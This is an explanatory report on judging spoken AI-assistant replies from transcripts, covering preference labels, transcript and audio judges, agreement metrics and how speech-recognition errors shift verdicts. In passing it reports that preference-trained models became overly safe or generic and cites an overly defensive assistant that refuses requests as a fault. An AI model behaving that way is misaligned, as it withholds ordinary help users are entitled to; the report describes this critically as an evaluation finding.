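# Judging spoken AI replies from transcripts: how the method works and what it loses

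## Spoken replies, preference labels and automatic judges

Modern voice assistants run on speech-to-speech models, which take a person's speech as input and return a spoken reply. Developers compare and improve these models by collecting judgments of which of two replies is better. Listeners can make these judgments, but a second model often makes them instead, and in many cases it reads a transcript rather than receiving the audio.

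Speech-to-speech models come in two designs. A cascaded model chains three parts: a recognizer (an automatic speech recognition system) that turns audio into text, a text-only language model that writes the answer, and a speech synthesizer that reads it out. An end-to-end model maps speech to speech directly. The cascade is easy to build, but Chandra, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing Between the Lines*, list its drawbacks as delay, recognition errors that carry into later stages, and little access to the user's tone. *WavBench* (2026) describes the early systems as cascades and names Qwen3-Omni and Kimi-Audio among the newer end-to-end ones. Some of the newer models still have separate parts internally. In the "Thinker-Talker" design that *DialectS2S* (2026) describes, a large language model does the reasoning and a smaller model generates the speech. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice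 agents* still recommends a chained pipeline to anyone who wants to inspect or change the text between stages.

Most of what follows uses one example. A user says, in a breaking voice, that her father went into hospital last night and she has to cancel tomorrow's meetings. Two assistants answer with the same words: "I'm so sorry. Shall I write to everyone and cancel for you?" The first speaks softly and slowly and pauses after "sorry". The second speaks quickly and brightly, as if confirming an order. Suppose listeners prefer the warm reply to the brisk one.

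### Preference labels and AI feedback

A preference label records which of two replies to the same user is better. Some labelling schemes force a winner, and others allow a tie. Chandra and colleagues use a typed tie, which is marked either "both good" or "both bad". If both assistants had been brisk with the distressed user, a plain tie would not show that neither reply was acceptable.

Developers use preference labels either to fit a reward model, whose scores guide later training, or to train the assistant directly. The direct method, called direct preference optimization, makes the chosen reply more probable relative to the rejected one, measured against a reference copy of the model. *NaturalFlow* (2026) describes this method for speech translation.

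Reinforcement learning from human feedback is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, when a model supplies the preference labels instead of people. Anthropic introduced the term in its work on Constitutional AI. According to the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), RLAIF replaces the probability that a person prefers one reply to another with the probability that an AI does, and it works only as well as the two match. AI labels are used mostly because they are cheaper. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated 6 cents for an AI label and 67 cents for a human one. A textbook with the same title as the review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), puts a human label at a dollar or more as of 2026 and an AI label at under one cent. Human labelling is even slower for speech, because a rater has to listen to both recordings. As a rule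 of thumb, the textbook describes AI labels as "low-noise and high-bias", meaning that they are consistent but repeat the same errors.

AI companies already use transcript-based feedback. *Voxtral* (2025) reports that Mistral AI, for its speech-understanding model, replaced the audio in each conversation with its transcription and had a text reward model rank two sampled replies. Voxtral answers in text, so this removed only the sound of the user's speech. When an assistant answers aloud, transcription also removes the sound of the reply being judged.

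### Three kinds of judge

In "LLM-as-a-judge", a model scores or compares outputs in place of human raters. According to *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (2026), the practice began with written text and later spread to audio. It has three versions for spoken replies, which differ in what the judging model receives.

A transcript judge is a text-only language model that rates spoken replies from their transcripts. Together, the speech recognizer and the judge form a cascaded, or transcribe-then-judge, pipeline. Developers can use this pipeline to judge any assistant, whether the assistant itself is cascaded or end-to-end. If the recognizer makes no mistakes, the judge receives the same twelve words for both replies to the distressed user, so it can only return a tie or guess. A better prompt or a stronger language model will not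 help, because the transcripts do not contain the difference between the replies.

An audio judge takes the recordings themselves as input. It may be a general-purpose audio model with a suitable prompt, as studied in *AudioJudge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025), or a model fine-tuned for judging, such as the one in *SageLM* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). An audio judge could in principle tell a warm reply from a brisk one, but its verdict does not necessarily depend on the sound.

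The remaining option is a text judge that reads an annotated transcript, which includes labels or measurements of how the words sounded. TRACE, a system by Chandra and colleagues, gives a text model a structured record of each reply containing the transcript, scores for emotions and accents, pitch, loudness, words per minute and estimates of audio quality on a five-point scale. In the example, the warm reply might be labelled with 120 words per minute and a high score for sadness, and the brisk one with 210 and a high score for happiness. A text model can work out from those figures which reply suits bad news. *MTalk-Bench* (2025) also uses annotations, including ones for background sounds. A judge that reads annotations still can't detect anything about the sound that the annotation tools fail to measure.

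Low cost is again part of the transcript judge's appeal. Chandra and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge one benchmark of about 500 pairs, which cost $2.76 with the transcript judge, $4.16 with the annotated version and $12.53 with the audio judge.

### Content, voice quality and delivery

Listeners can prefer one reply to another for quite different reasons, and the research sorts these under three headings. *Content* is what the reply says: whether it is accurate and does what the user asked. *Voice quality* is how clear, natural and free of noise or artefacts the speech sounds. *Delivery* is how the assistant says the words: tone, emotion, emphasis, pitch, loudness, pace and pauses. (Most papers call delivery "paralinguistics".)

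A reply can fall short of the warm one in content, voice quality or delivery alone. An assistant that offers to cancel next week's meetings fails on content. One that gets the day right but has crackle and echo in its audio fails on voice quality. The brisk reply fails only on delivery. A transcript preserves the content error but loses the delivery problem, and it also loses the voice quality problem unless the noise garbles the speech recognizer's output.

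These categories overlap. Manakul and colleagues put fluency, naturalness and correct pronunciation under speech quality, but accent under paralinguistics. A flat, robotic reading could reasonably lose marks under either. Chandra and colleagues also ask, as part of delivery, whether the reply reflects a correct reading of the emotion in the user's voice. Judging that requires recordings of both the user and the reply. A bright tone is a fault here because of how the user sounded, but it would suit someone cancelling meetings to go on holiday.

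### Measuring agreement on single pairs

The usual test of a judge is to compare its labels with those of human listeners on the same pairs. Suppose a listener and a judge each give a verdict on ten pairs of replies:

| Listener's verdict | Judge: first better | Judge: second better | Judge: tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First better (4 pairs) | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Second better (4 pairs) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Tie (2 pairs) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

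**Accuracy** is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts are identical. Here that is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 of 10, or 60%. How good 60% is depends on the number of possible labels. Uniform guessing scores 50% when raters must pick a winner, 33% when they may also call a tie, and 25% when ties are split into two types.

The **half-credit agreement score**, which Ge and colleagues took from an earlier text judge called PandaLM, is more forgiving. It gives 1 for a match, 0 for opposite verdicts, and 0.5 when one side names a winner and the other calls a tie. The judge above has six matches, two opposite verdicts and two half-credits, so it scores 7 out of 10, or 70%. Because the two measures give different scores for the same ten verdicts, one study's "agreement" can't be compared directly with another's "accuracy".

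Half-credit also rewards a judge for calling too many ties. A judge that called all ten pairs a tie would have an accuracy of 20% but an agreement score of 60%. A transcript judge could well do this, since a tie is a reasonable verdict whenever two replies have the same words.

**Cohen's kappa** corrects for agreement that would arise by chance, given how often each side uses each label:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

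In the table, the listener says "first" 40% of the time, "second" 40% and "tie" 20%. The judge's shares are 50%, 30% and 20%. If the two sets of verdicts were independent, they would still agree on 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.36 of pairs. Kappa is therefore (0.60 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On a common scale that Chandra and colleagues cite, "substantial" agreement starts at 0.61. The judge that always calls a tie gets a kappa of exactly 0.

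### Correlation, and the ranking of systems

Some judges give scores instead of picking winners, and their agreement with listeners is usually measured by correlation. **Pearson correlation** runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. **Spearman correlation** is the same calculation on ranks, so only the order counts. Say listeners score four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge scores them 1, 2, 3 and 10. The order is the same, so Spearman is 1. Pearson is 0.89 because the judge's 10 keeps the scores from following a straight line.

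Neither measure requires the judge's scores to match the listeners'. If a judge always scores replies two points higher than the listeners do, its scores correlate perfectly with theirs but never match them. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) therefore tests text judges first for correlation and then for agreement, using kappa.

Correlations are most often reported for whole systems. Pair-level agreement measures whether the judge and a listener agree about a given pair of replies. System-level agreement measures whether the judge and listeners rank the assistants in the same order after each assistant's results are averaged over many comparisons. Either can be high while the other is low.

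Suppose listeners compare three assistants, A, B and C, 100 times per pairing, with no ties. They prefer A to B in 80 comparisons, B to C in 70, and A to C in 90. A judge then copies each verdict with 60% probability and otherwise reverses it. A's expected wins over B fall to 80 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.4 = 56. By the same calculation, B can expect 54 wins over C, and A can expect 58 over C. The margins are much smaller, but the assistant that listeners preferred is still expected to win each pairing.

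A second judge matches the listeners on every comparison that involves C. But it picks B over A all 100 times, because B's replies are wordier.

| | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate | Accuracy on pairs | Spearman with listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners | 85% | 45% | 20% | – | – |
| Judge with random errors | 57% | 49% | 44% | 60% | 1.0 |
| Judge with one fixed taste | 45% | 85% | 20% | 73% | 0.5 |

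The judge with more correct verdicts gets the ranking wrong. A correct ranking depends on whether a judge's mistakes cancel, and random mistakes do if there are enough comparisons. With 100 comparisons, B is expected to beat C 54 times, but will win 50 or fewer roughly one time in four. With 1,000 comparisons, the chance that B fails to come out ahead falls below one in a hundred. More comparisons don't correct the second judge's ranking, because its mistakes don't cancel.

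Manakul and colleagues found that an audio judge favoured longer replies but still ranked systems well. They explain that the bias mattered mainly on close pairs and favoured no particular system. Judges of written replies with low agreement with human votes can rank systems well or poorly. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) compared five judge models with human votes. One had a kappa of 0.30 and a Spearman correlation of 0.967 over nine systems, while another had a kappa of 0.05 and a correlation of 0.217.

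A high system-level correlation can also make a judge look better than it is. Swapping the top two of three systems lowers the Spearman correlation from 1 to 0.5, but the same swap among ten systems lowers it only to 0.99. A benchmark that includes several plainly weak assistants will therefore give a high correlation even for a judge that cannot separate the good ones. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) raises the same concern about judging search systems, and reports that even its best judge missed significant differences between some of the strong ones.

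For preference labels, the pair-level figure is more relevant because each label compares two particular replies. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) makes a similar point about choosing the best of several answers to one prompt, a task at which a good ranker of models may still do poorly. Over thousands of labels, random errors should partly cancel in training, much as they do in the win rates above, but a blind spot will not. If every pair of warm and brisk replies with the same words is labelled a tie or decided at random, the labels contain no signal in favour of warmth, however many the developer collects.

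## How a transcribe-then-judge pipeline produces a label

A transcribe-then-judge pipeline starts from one user turn and ends with a preference label. The table shows the version in which the judge compares two replies side by side.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prepare the user's turn | A recording of the user, or a written request that a synthesizer reads aloud | Audio for the assistant and text for the judge |
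| 2. Sample replies | The user's audio | Two spoken replies, A and B |
| 3. Recognize speech | The audio of A and B | Two raw transcripts |
| 4. Clean up | The raw transcripts | Two texts in the same format |
| 5. Judge | The user's words, A's text, B's text, and a prompt with a rubric | A verdict, often with a reason |
| 6. Judge again | The same material, with B's text before A's | A second verdict |
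| 7. Record the label | Both verdicts | "A is better", "B is better" or a tie |

The pipeline doesn't use the recordings after step 3. Developers differ mainly in where they get the text and how they turn the judge's output into a label.

### From speech to text

The judge needs the user's request as well as the reply. If a developer writes the requests and has a synthesizer read them aloud, the exact words are already available. With real users, a speech recognizer has to transcribe the request too, so the judge may be comparing replies to a garbled question. The reply-quality prompt in *Liberating LLM Capabilities in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (2026) gives the judge, GPT-5, transcriptions of the user's instruction and the reply, but no other information about the exchange.

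The two replies usually come from the same model, which the developer runs several times with some randomness. In *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026) used an assistant that writes out its reply before speaking it. They sampled ten texts per user turn to get replies with different content, and ten spoken versions of the same text to get replies that differed only in sound. A transcript judge is useful only for the pairs with different texts.

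A recognizer then transcribes each reply. Whisper, which OpenAI released openly, is a common choice. Recognition errors can change a verdict, so some developers try to prevent the worst ones or filter them out before judging. *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions* (Wu, Mazaré and colleagues, 2025) removed conversations with recurrent errors, such as strings of meaningless letters. *Align-SLM* (Lin, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2024) had a model continue short clips of speech. Each clip ended at the word boundary nearest to three seconds, because cutting a word in half could cause recognition errors in the continuation.

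Clean-up can include dividing the transcript into turns and labelling the speakers. *MultiTalk* (2026), which covers conversations among several people, starts a new segment after 1.2 seconds of silence and replaces the speakers' names with letters. Using the same format for both texts matters most when they come from different sources. One may have numerals and bullet points while the other is a plain run of words, and the judge could reward formatting that no listener would hear.

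### From text to verdict

The rubric defines what the judge should reward. In the GPT-5 prompt, a reply scores 1 if it is largely irrelevant or incorrect and 5 if it is exceptionally relevant, accurate and to the point. The judge returns only the number. *SteerDuplex* (2026) instead has its judge write a one-sentence reason before giving a score. Language models generate text from left to right, so a score can depend on a written reason only if the reason comes first. The prompt also sets 3 as the score for a typical reply that is acceptable but imperfect. *Instruct-FD* (2026) also gives its judge a reference transcript as a model answer.

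When a judge compares two replies in one prompt, it may favour one because of its position. Developers can check for this by asking twice, with the order reversed the second time. Suppose reply A to the user with the father in hospital offers to cancel tomorrow's meetings, and reply B offers to cancel next week's. If the judge picks A in both orders, the label is "A is better".

The warm reply and the brisk one have identical transcripts, so a judge that has to name a winner might choose whichever text comes first. If the pipeline runs both orders, the judge would pick the warm reply in one and the brisk reply in the other, and the pipeline would record a tie or discard the pair. With a single order, it would record a baseless preference. Reversing the order doubles the number of calls to the judge, and it doesn't correct biases unrelated to position, such as favoring long replies.

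Many pipelines avoid the problem by scoring each reply on its own, but they then need a rule for turning scores into pairs. Lin and colleagues scored continuations from 1 to 5, and at first required the preferred continuation to score at least 3 and the rejected one to score 1. They broke ties for the highest or lowest score at random. *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) discards an instruction unless its best reply scores at least 90. Another reply can serve as the rejected one only if 1.5 times its score is below the best score, so if the best reply scores 90, the rejected one must score below 60.

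These margins remove close calls, on which a judge is more likely to be wrong. They also remove subtle differences from the training data.

### Using the model's own text

Many speech models emit text alongside their audio. A developer can give that text to the judge and skip the recognizer, which saves a step and avoids recognition errors. But the verdict then applies to the spoken reply only if the audio contains the same words. Suppose the model writes "Shall I write to everyone and cancel for you?" but its audio breaks off after "everyone". A judge that reads the model's text would give full credit for an offer the user never heard. A recognizer's transcript of the audio would probably have shown that the last words were missing.

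Ma, Tao and Guo (2025) used both sources of text in *C3*, a benchmark of 1,079 difficult dialogue items in English and Chinese that tests models on ambiguity, omitted words, pronouns and conversations of several turns. For most models, they judged the text that came with the audio. For Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai, they transcribed the audio with Whisper because, they said, it produced no corresponding text. But Wu and colleagues describe Moshi as generating text in time with its speech, so this step may have been unnecessary. Transcribing only Moshi's audio also meant that recognition errors could affect its results but not those of the other models. Moshi had the lowest English accuracy, at 11.9%, but recognition errors alone probably don't explain the gap between it and the next-lowest model, which scored 23.7%.

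For items where correctness depended on how the reply sounded, Ma and colleagues had three human experts listen to each reply and vote on whether it was correct. Some of these items ask a model to repeat a sentence with the right pause or intonation, and a transcript can't show whether it succeeded. Stress can also change meaning. "A green house" is a glass building for plants when "green" is stressed and a house painted green when "house" is stressed.

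On the other items, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 compared each reply with a reference answer. To check these judgments, three experts also labelled the replies of one model, GPT-4o-Audio-Preview, and every correlation between judge and experts was above 0.87. This is strong evidence for judging from text when there is a known answer, but it may not carry over to choosing the better of two acceptable replies, which is harder.

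*TELEVAL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of Chinese spoken interaction, scored text and audio separately, partly to keep recognition errors out of the content scores. GPT-4o rated the text of each open-ended reply three times on a scale from 0 to 5. Its ratings correlated with those of human annotators at above 0.77. Separate tools rated the audio for voice quality and emotion.

Li and colleagues also tested whether each model's speech matched its text. They transcribed each spoken reply, applied the same clean-up to the transcript and the model's text, and counted the differences. They defined consistency as 1 minus the error rate, measured in characters for Chinese and in words for English. Of the twelve models, Qwen2.5-Omni had the highest consistency, at 98.83%, and nine others were above 90%. SpeechGPT-2.0-preview reached 83.34% and Mimo-Audio-Instruct 31.61%.

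Mimo-Audio-Instruct also had the highest text scores of the twelve for safety and morality and for understanding distorted speech. A judge that read only its text would have rated it among the best on those tasks, although its audio apparently often didn't match the text. Li and colleagues point out that some of the mismatch may come from the recognizer. The model also had by far the worst voice quality, which would make its speech harder to transcribe. Whatever the cause of the mismatch, the model's text is a poor guide to what a user would hear.

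A developer can run the same comparison on each reply before using its label. Arora and colleagues also used it to train a model. They built 61,000 pairs of spoken replies with the same text, in which a speech recognizer's transcript of one reply matched the text more closely than its transcript of the other. After they trained the model on these pairs, the word error rate between its text and the transcript of its speech fell from 6.1% to 3.3%.

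### Why developers judge text

In November 2024, the survey *WavChat* called preference training for spoken dialogue models "virtually absent" and named *Align-SLM* as a pioneer. Lin and colleagues, who developed *Align-SLM*, had considered human listeners the ideal source of labels, but too slow and expensive.

Lin and colleagues used Mistral 7B, an openly released language model, as a judge without training it further, and Arora and colleagues did the same with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B. Both models were already available, so neither team had to collect listeners' ratings or train an audio judge first. The rubrics also needed little change, because a judge can rate a transcript for relevance and accuracy much as it would rate a typed reply.

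Developers also use text judges on speech when testing a model rather than training it. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (2025), a benchmark for "full-duplex" assistants, which can listen and speak at the same time, uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to score transcripts of whole sessions and even to rate how fluently the assistant takes turns. For audio generation, the *StepAudio 3 Gen Technical Report* (2026) describes an audio model that writes a caption describing the sound of each generated clip, and a text model that scores the caption against the original instruction.

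Privacy was another reason for using transcripts in the work on Moshi. Wu and colleagues transcribed what users said and then discarded their audio, so they could keep the conversations for labelling without storing their voices.

Running a recognizer and a language model on every sampled reply is slow, so developers often make the labels before training begins. Lin and colleagues found it computationally infeasible to synthesize, transcribe and score new continuations throughout training. Direct preference optimization suited their work because it can use a fixed set of pairs labeled in advance.

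### What training on these labels achieved

Lin and colleagues had to use a speech recognizer because the model they worked with, TWIST, continues a clip of speech without producing any text. For each clip, they sampled several continuations, transcribed them with Whisper and had Mistral 7B score how likely and meaningful each one was, given the words of the clip. Highly repetitive continuations counted as rejected whatever their score. In a second round, the team raised the minimum score for a preferred continuation from 3 to 4 and the maximum score for a rejected one from 1 to 2.

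After the first round, the larger version of TWIST, with 7 billion parameters, chose the on-topic ending of a spoken story 83.8% of the time, up from 75.4%. GPT-4o, which was not used for the labelling, rated its continuations 3.50, up from 2.70. The team reports that human listeners also found the continuations more meaningful.

A comparison on the smaller model suggests that the judge's labels were more useful for training than labels from a simpler text measure. The team made a second set of labels by choosing the continuation with the lowest perplexity, meaning the one whose text was most predictable to a language model. Training on those labels lowered accuracy on the story test from 69.7% to 67.7%, while training on the Mistral labels raised it to 74.2%. An automatic estimate of voice quality barely changed with the Mistral labels, from 3.99 to 3.98, as expected from labels based on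 words. In the larger model it rose from 3.80 to 4.08, perhaps because unclear speech produced poor transcripts, which the judge then marked down.

Arora and colleagues report smaller gains from their content labels. Their assistant generated replies to turns from recorded telephone conversations, and Qwen2.5-72B rated the written text of each reply from 0 to 10 for coherence, relevance and fit with the conversation. These ratings produced 51,100 pairs without the use of a speech recognizer. After training, the average score on a test set rose only from 6.18 to 6.33, but the share of replies scoring below 5 fell from 10.2% to 7.1%. Training seems to have removed bad replies more than it improved good ones, and they noticed that some replies became overly safe or generic.

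For that test, Arora and colleagues transcribed the spoken replies and used a smaller Qwen2.5 model as the judge. Two models from the same family may well share biases. The team did not check the labels with human raters, and it lists the reliance on automatic judges as a limitation.

To build their pairs, Wu and colleagues let the public talk to Moshi and transcribed both sides, with a time for every word. Mistral Large 2 rated Moshi's replies from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, including helpfulness, safety, accuracy, interrupting the user and failing to answer. Another criterion was "tone", but the example given, an overly defensive assistant that often refuses requests, is about wording. When a reply scored badly, Mistral Large 2 usually wrote a better one, and a synthesizer read it out in Moshi's voice. The flagged reply and its replacement formed a pair. If the only fault was that Moshi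 had interrupted, the replacement kept the same words but started later.

The final training set had 93,490 pairs. Moshi's average accuracy on three sets of spoken questions rose from 36.1% to 39.2%, and its average on two safety tests from 70.9% to 77.8%. Most of this improvement may have come from teaching Moshi to answer at all. In separate runs, Wu and colleagues trained it on different parts of the data:

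| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Question accuracy | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 36.1% | 70.9% |
| Faulty content against better content | 30,045 | 36.7% | 67.7% |
| Interrupting the user against waiting | 16,177 | 37.2% | 70.1% |
| Staying silent against answering | 72,223 | 39.4% | 77.2% |

The content pairs depend most on the judge's reading of what Moshi said. By themselves they hardly improved accuracy, and the safety average fell. The silence pairs accounted for nearly all of the gain. Wu and colleagues found the long silences with a program that needs only the word times, because language models don't always assess times reliably. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since there were less than half as many content pairs. The language model also wrote the answers that replaced the silences, so its text still shaped what Moshi learned.

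Wu and colleagues then had people rate 99 conversations with each version of Moshi. In conversations of about 30 seconds, the trained version did better on coherence, engagement and relevance, but results for longer conversations were mixed. The raters worked from transcripts, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this evaluation may under-represent how the speech sounded.

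## Recognition errors and how they shift verdicts

A recognition error can make a good reply look bad or a bad reply look good. Suppose an assistant says, "I have not cancelled Thursday's meeting." If the recognizer drops "not", the judge reads the opposite of what the assistant said. If the assistant slurs the sentence so badly that the user can barely follow it, but the recognizer guesses the intended words, the judge reads a clear reply.

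The table gives a made-up example of each main type of error.

| Type of error | What the assistant says | What the judge reads | How the reply looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name or rare word misheard | "I'll write to Siobhan" | "I'll write to Chevron" | Worse |
| Quiet words dropped | "I'm so sorry. Shall I cancel?" | "Shall I cancel?" | Worse |
| Text invented | A pause after the reply | "Thanks for watching" | Worse |
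| Mispronunciation repaired | "Your meedings tomorrow" | "Your meetings tomorrow" | Better |
| Filler or repetition removed | "Shall I, um, shall I cancel?" | "Shall I cancel?" | Better |
| Number rewritten | "At one thousand two hundred and thirty" | "At 12:30" | Better |
| Negation lost | "I have not cancelled it" | "I have cancelled it" | Better or worse |

### Correct speech, garbled transcript

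Names and other rare words are the hardest for recognizers, even when a person says them properly. In *Measuring the Verifier's Floor*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) ran three recognizers on human recordings of known sentences. In a set of audiobook recordings, OWSM v3.1 missed 1.5% of the common words but 32.9% of the very rare ones, which occur less than about once in three million words. Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 missed 31.8% and 30.3% of the very rare words in the same set. On a second set, with more names and numbers, OWSM v3.1 missed 66.7% of the very rare words.

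The team then had two speech synthesizers read the audiobook sentences several times. With OWSM as the only check, the synthesizers seemed to get 10–13% of the very rare words wrong. When the team counted an error only if all three recognizers missed the word in every version, the figure fell to 3–5%, so most of the apparent mistakes may have been OWSM's. Borodin and colleagues have not yet run a listening test to confirm this. About half of the remaining errors may be differences in spelling, such as "Bessy" and "Bessie".

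In telecom and retail calls, *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found recognition errors mainly on names, order numbers, phone numbers, and email and web addresses. Those errors came from transcribing the callers, but voice assistants often have to say the same kinds of words, for example when reading back an order number, which poses the same problem for the recognizer.

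Expressive synthetic speech also produces more errors than plain reading. In *ASR for Affective Speech*, Wu and Lee (2026) had three synthesizers read audiobook sentences in angry, happy, neutral, sad and surprised voices, and transcribed the results with Qwen2-Audio. The word error rate (the number of words substituted, dropped or inserted, divided by the number of words in the correct text) was 1.7% for the original human recordings, 3.6% for the synthesizer CosyVoice2, 7.4% for MaskGCT and 9.2% for EmoVoice. Most errors were substitutions.

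Wu and Lee attribute the increase to emotional expression, since automatic estimates of voice quality were high for all three synthesizers. But these rates combine all five voices, including the neutral one, and count any words the synthesizers got wrong. MaskGCT and EmoVoice had more inserted and missing words than CosyVoice2. Either the synthesizers repeated and skipped words or the recognizer added and dropped them, and the transcripts alone don't show which. Further training of the recognizer cut its error rate on a selected set of EmoVoice recordings from 5.0% to 2.8%. That suggests the recognizer caused some of the errors, although the training may also have made it write the expected word regardless of what the synthesizer produced.

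Very quiet speech can lose words before recognition starts, because many systems first run a speech detector that discards audio it classifies as silence. In tests on whispered speech, *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) found that some dictation systems left out 26–32% of the words and others at most 3%. With a less strict detector, one of these systems, Qwen, left out 5.7% of the words instead of 32.2%. Whispering is an extreme case, but a strict detector could also remove a softly spoken "I'm so sorry" from the warm reply. The judge would then prefer the brisk reply because its transcript was complete.

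### Faulty speech, fluent transcript

Recognizers use the surrounding words to infer what someone probably said. This helps when correct speech is unclear, but it hides the speaker's real mistakes.

*Evaluating ASR robustness to spontaneous speech errors* (Alderete, Hui and Mohan, 2025) tested WhisperX, a system built on Whisper, on 5,300 slips of the tongue from podcasts. When a speaker mispronounced a word, WhisperX transcribed the intended word 81% of the time and the mispronounced form only 2% of the time. When the speaker said a different word, such as "username" for "password", it transcribed the intended word 43% of the time and the spoken one 31%. Some speakers corrected themselves, so the audio also contained the intended word. The program that sorted the transcripts was only about 85% accurate, but its errors can't account for the gap between 81% and 2%.

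The same thing happens with synthetic speech. Luo and Wan (2026), in *ASR-Roundtrip Evaluation Can Mask Context- and Convention-Dependent Reading Errors in Chinese News*, had a synthesizer read 110 news items containing scores, units, model names and similar expressions. Human reviewers found that it misread 55 of them. In 46 of those 55, at least one recognizer setup still produced the correct written form. For example, the synthesizer read the snooker score 13-11 as a range and the Il-76 aircraft as "Il minus 76". When Luo and Wan transcribed the misread expressions without their surrounding sentences, 18 of the 46 errors showed up in the transcripts, so the context had probably helped to hide them. Luo and Wan deliberately chose expressions that are easy to misread, so 46 in 55 is not an estimate for ordinary speech.

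The choice of recognizer made a large difference. Across 97 hidden misreadings from two synthesizers, Qwen3-ASR wrote the correct form in 40 cases and Paraformer in only 2. A more accurate recognizer may be worse for catching mispronunciations. *Unlocking Large Audio-Language Models for Interactive Language Learning* (2026) compared five recognizers as the first stage of a system for detecting mispronunciations by non-native speakers of English. The one with the highest word error rate, 16.4%, gave the best detection because the stronger recognizers corrected the speakers' mistakes. A developer who picks the recognizer with the lowest error rate may therefore get a judge that rarely notices bad pronunciation. A weaker recognizer would expose more of it but would also garble more good replies.

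Transcripts can lose fillers and casual forms too. *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments* (2025) reports that Whisper transcribed "gonna" as "going to". Such changes hardly matter when judging factual accuracy, but if the rubric covers fluency or naturalness, the judge will be rating wording that differs from what was spoken.

Numbers cause a related problem. *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (Kacprzak and Fraś, 2026) reports that Whisper mostly writes them as digits, while another recognizer, Canary-1B, spells them out. "1984" in a transcript could stand for "nineteen eighty-four", "one thousand nine hundred and eighty-four" or four separate digits. Only the first would sound right as a year, and only the last as a door code. Kacprzak and Fraś got Whisper to spell out numbers by including spelled-out numbers in its prompt. On English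 recordings from the European Parliament, this raised Whisper's error rate by about half a percentage point, measured after they had put all the numbers in the same format.

### Why word error rate predicts label damage poorly

Developers usually choose a recognizer by its word error rate, which counts every wrong word equally. *SMART* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two recognizers transcribed "There are no new memories added; you have not changed the story." One left out "not", which reverses the meaning but counts as only one error in twelve words, or 8.33%. The other kept "not" but added "Uh, well" at the start, which doubled the error rate to 16.67% without changing the meaning.

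SMART is a method for counting only the errors that matter. It divides the transcript and the correct text into short corresponding segments. Wherever they differ, a language model answers a fixed set of questions, including whether a reader could recover the meaning from the surrounding sentences. Fixed rules then use the answers to label the difference "consequential" or "inconsequential". In the example, the dropped "not" still scores 8.33% and the fillers score zero. SMART's labels matched the majority view of five human annotators 92.5% of the time.

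Gu and colleagues applied the method to seven recognizers. Dividing each recognizer's meaning-based error rate by its ordinary error rate shows that between 31% and 66% of errors were consequential, depending on the recognizer. Of the two best recognizers, Qwen3-ASR-Filetrans had a lower ordinary error rate than Doubao Filetrans (9.64% against 11.13%) but a slightly higher meaning-based rate (3.60% against 3.42%).

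Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition with Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation*, used an automated judge to measure how often recognition errors changed the meaning of a whole utterance. On a set of English recordings, the word error rate was 11.92% and the meaning changed in 21.47% of utterances. On recordings that mix Mandarin and English, the error rate was only 6.65%, but the meaning changed in 28.57% of utterances. These shares may be too high, because when Gu and colleagues tested a similar judge on single segments, people considered only about 30% of the errors it flagged to be consequential. On whole utterances, however, the verdicts of Jiang and colleagues' judge correlated with average human ratings at 0.83 or above.

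Which errors count as serious also depends on the use. For *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025), clinicians labelled the clinical impact of recognition errors in doctor-patient conversations. A language model with an optimized prompt reproduced their labels with 90% accuracy and a kappa of 0.816. The same approach could work for preference labels if the rubric defined which errors were serious. A customer service rubric might rank a wrong order number as the most serious error.

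A capable judge can correct for some recognition errors. *An approach to measuring the performance of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) models* (2025) measured how much recognition errors affected language models' answers. Recognizers with clearly different word error rates differed less on this measure, because the language models compensated for some of the errors. A text judge can probably infer that "Chevron" was a colleague's name, but it cannot recover a missing "not" from a sentence that makes sense without it.

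Even a meaning-based error rate doesn't show how many labels are wrong. A label compares two replies, so a serious error in one may not change the label if the other is much worse, while a small error can change it if the two are close in quality. The effect on labels also depends on how errors are spread across replies. In 100 replies of 40 words each, a word error rate of 5% means 200 wrong words. These could be two harmless errors in every reply, or twenty errors in each of ten replies, making those ten impossible to understand.

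Word error rate also misses the tidying described above. With synthetic speech, the reference text is usually what the synthesizer was supposed to say. If the synthesizer mispronounces "meetings" and the recognizer writes "meetings", the measured error is zero. To find out how many labels are wrong, a developer could have people transcribe a sample of replies exactly as spoken, run the judge on both these and the recognizer's transcripts, and count the verdicts that change. This would catch wrong words and slips the recognizer hid, but not problems that don't appear even in an exact transcript.

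### SageLM's test on real replies

Ge and colleagues compared their audio judge, SageLM, with a transcript judge, GPT-4o reading Whisper's transcripts. Both judged replies from two real assistants, Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni, to questions from AlpacaEval, a set of instructions for testing language models. Measured against human annotators' verdicts, the transcript judge had 69.30% half-credit agreement and 53.80% accuracy, while SageLM had 87.97% and 81.01%.

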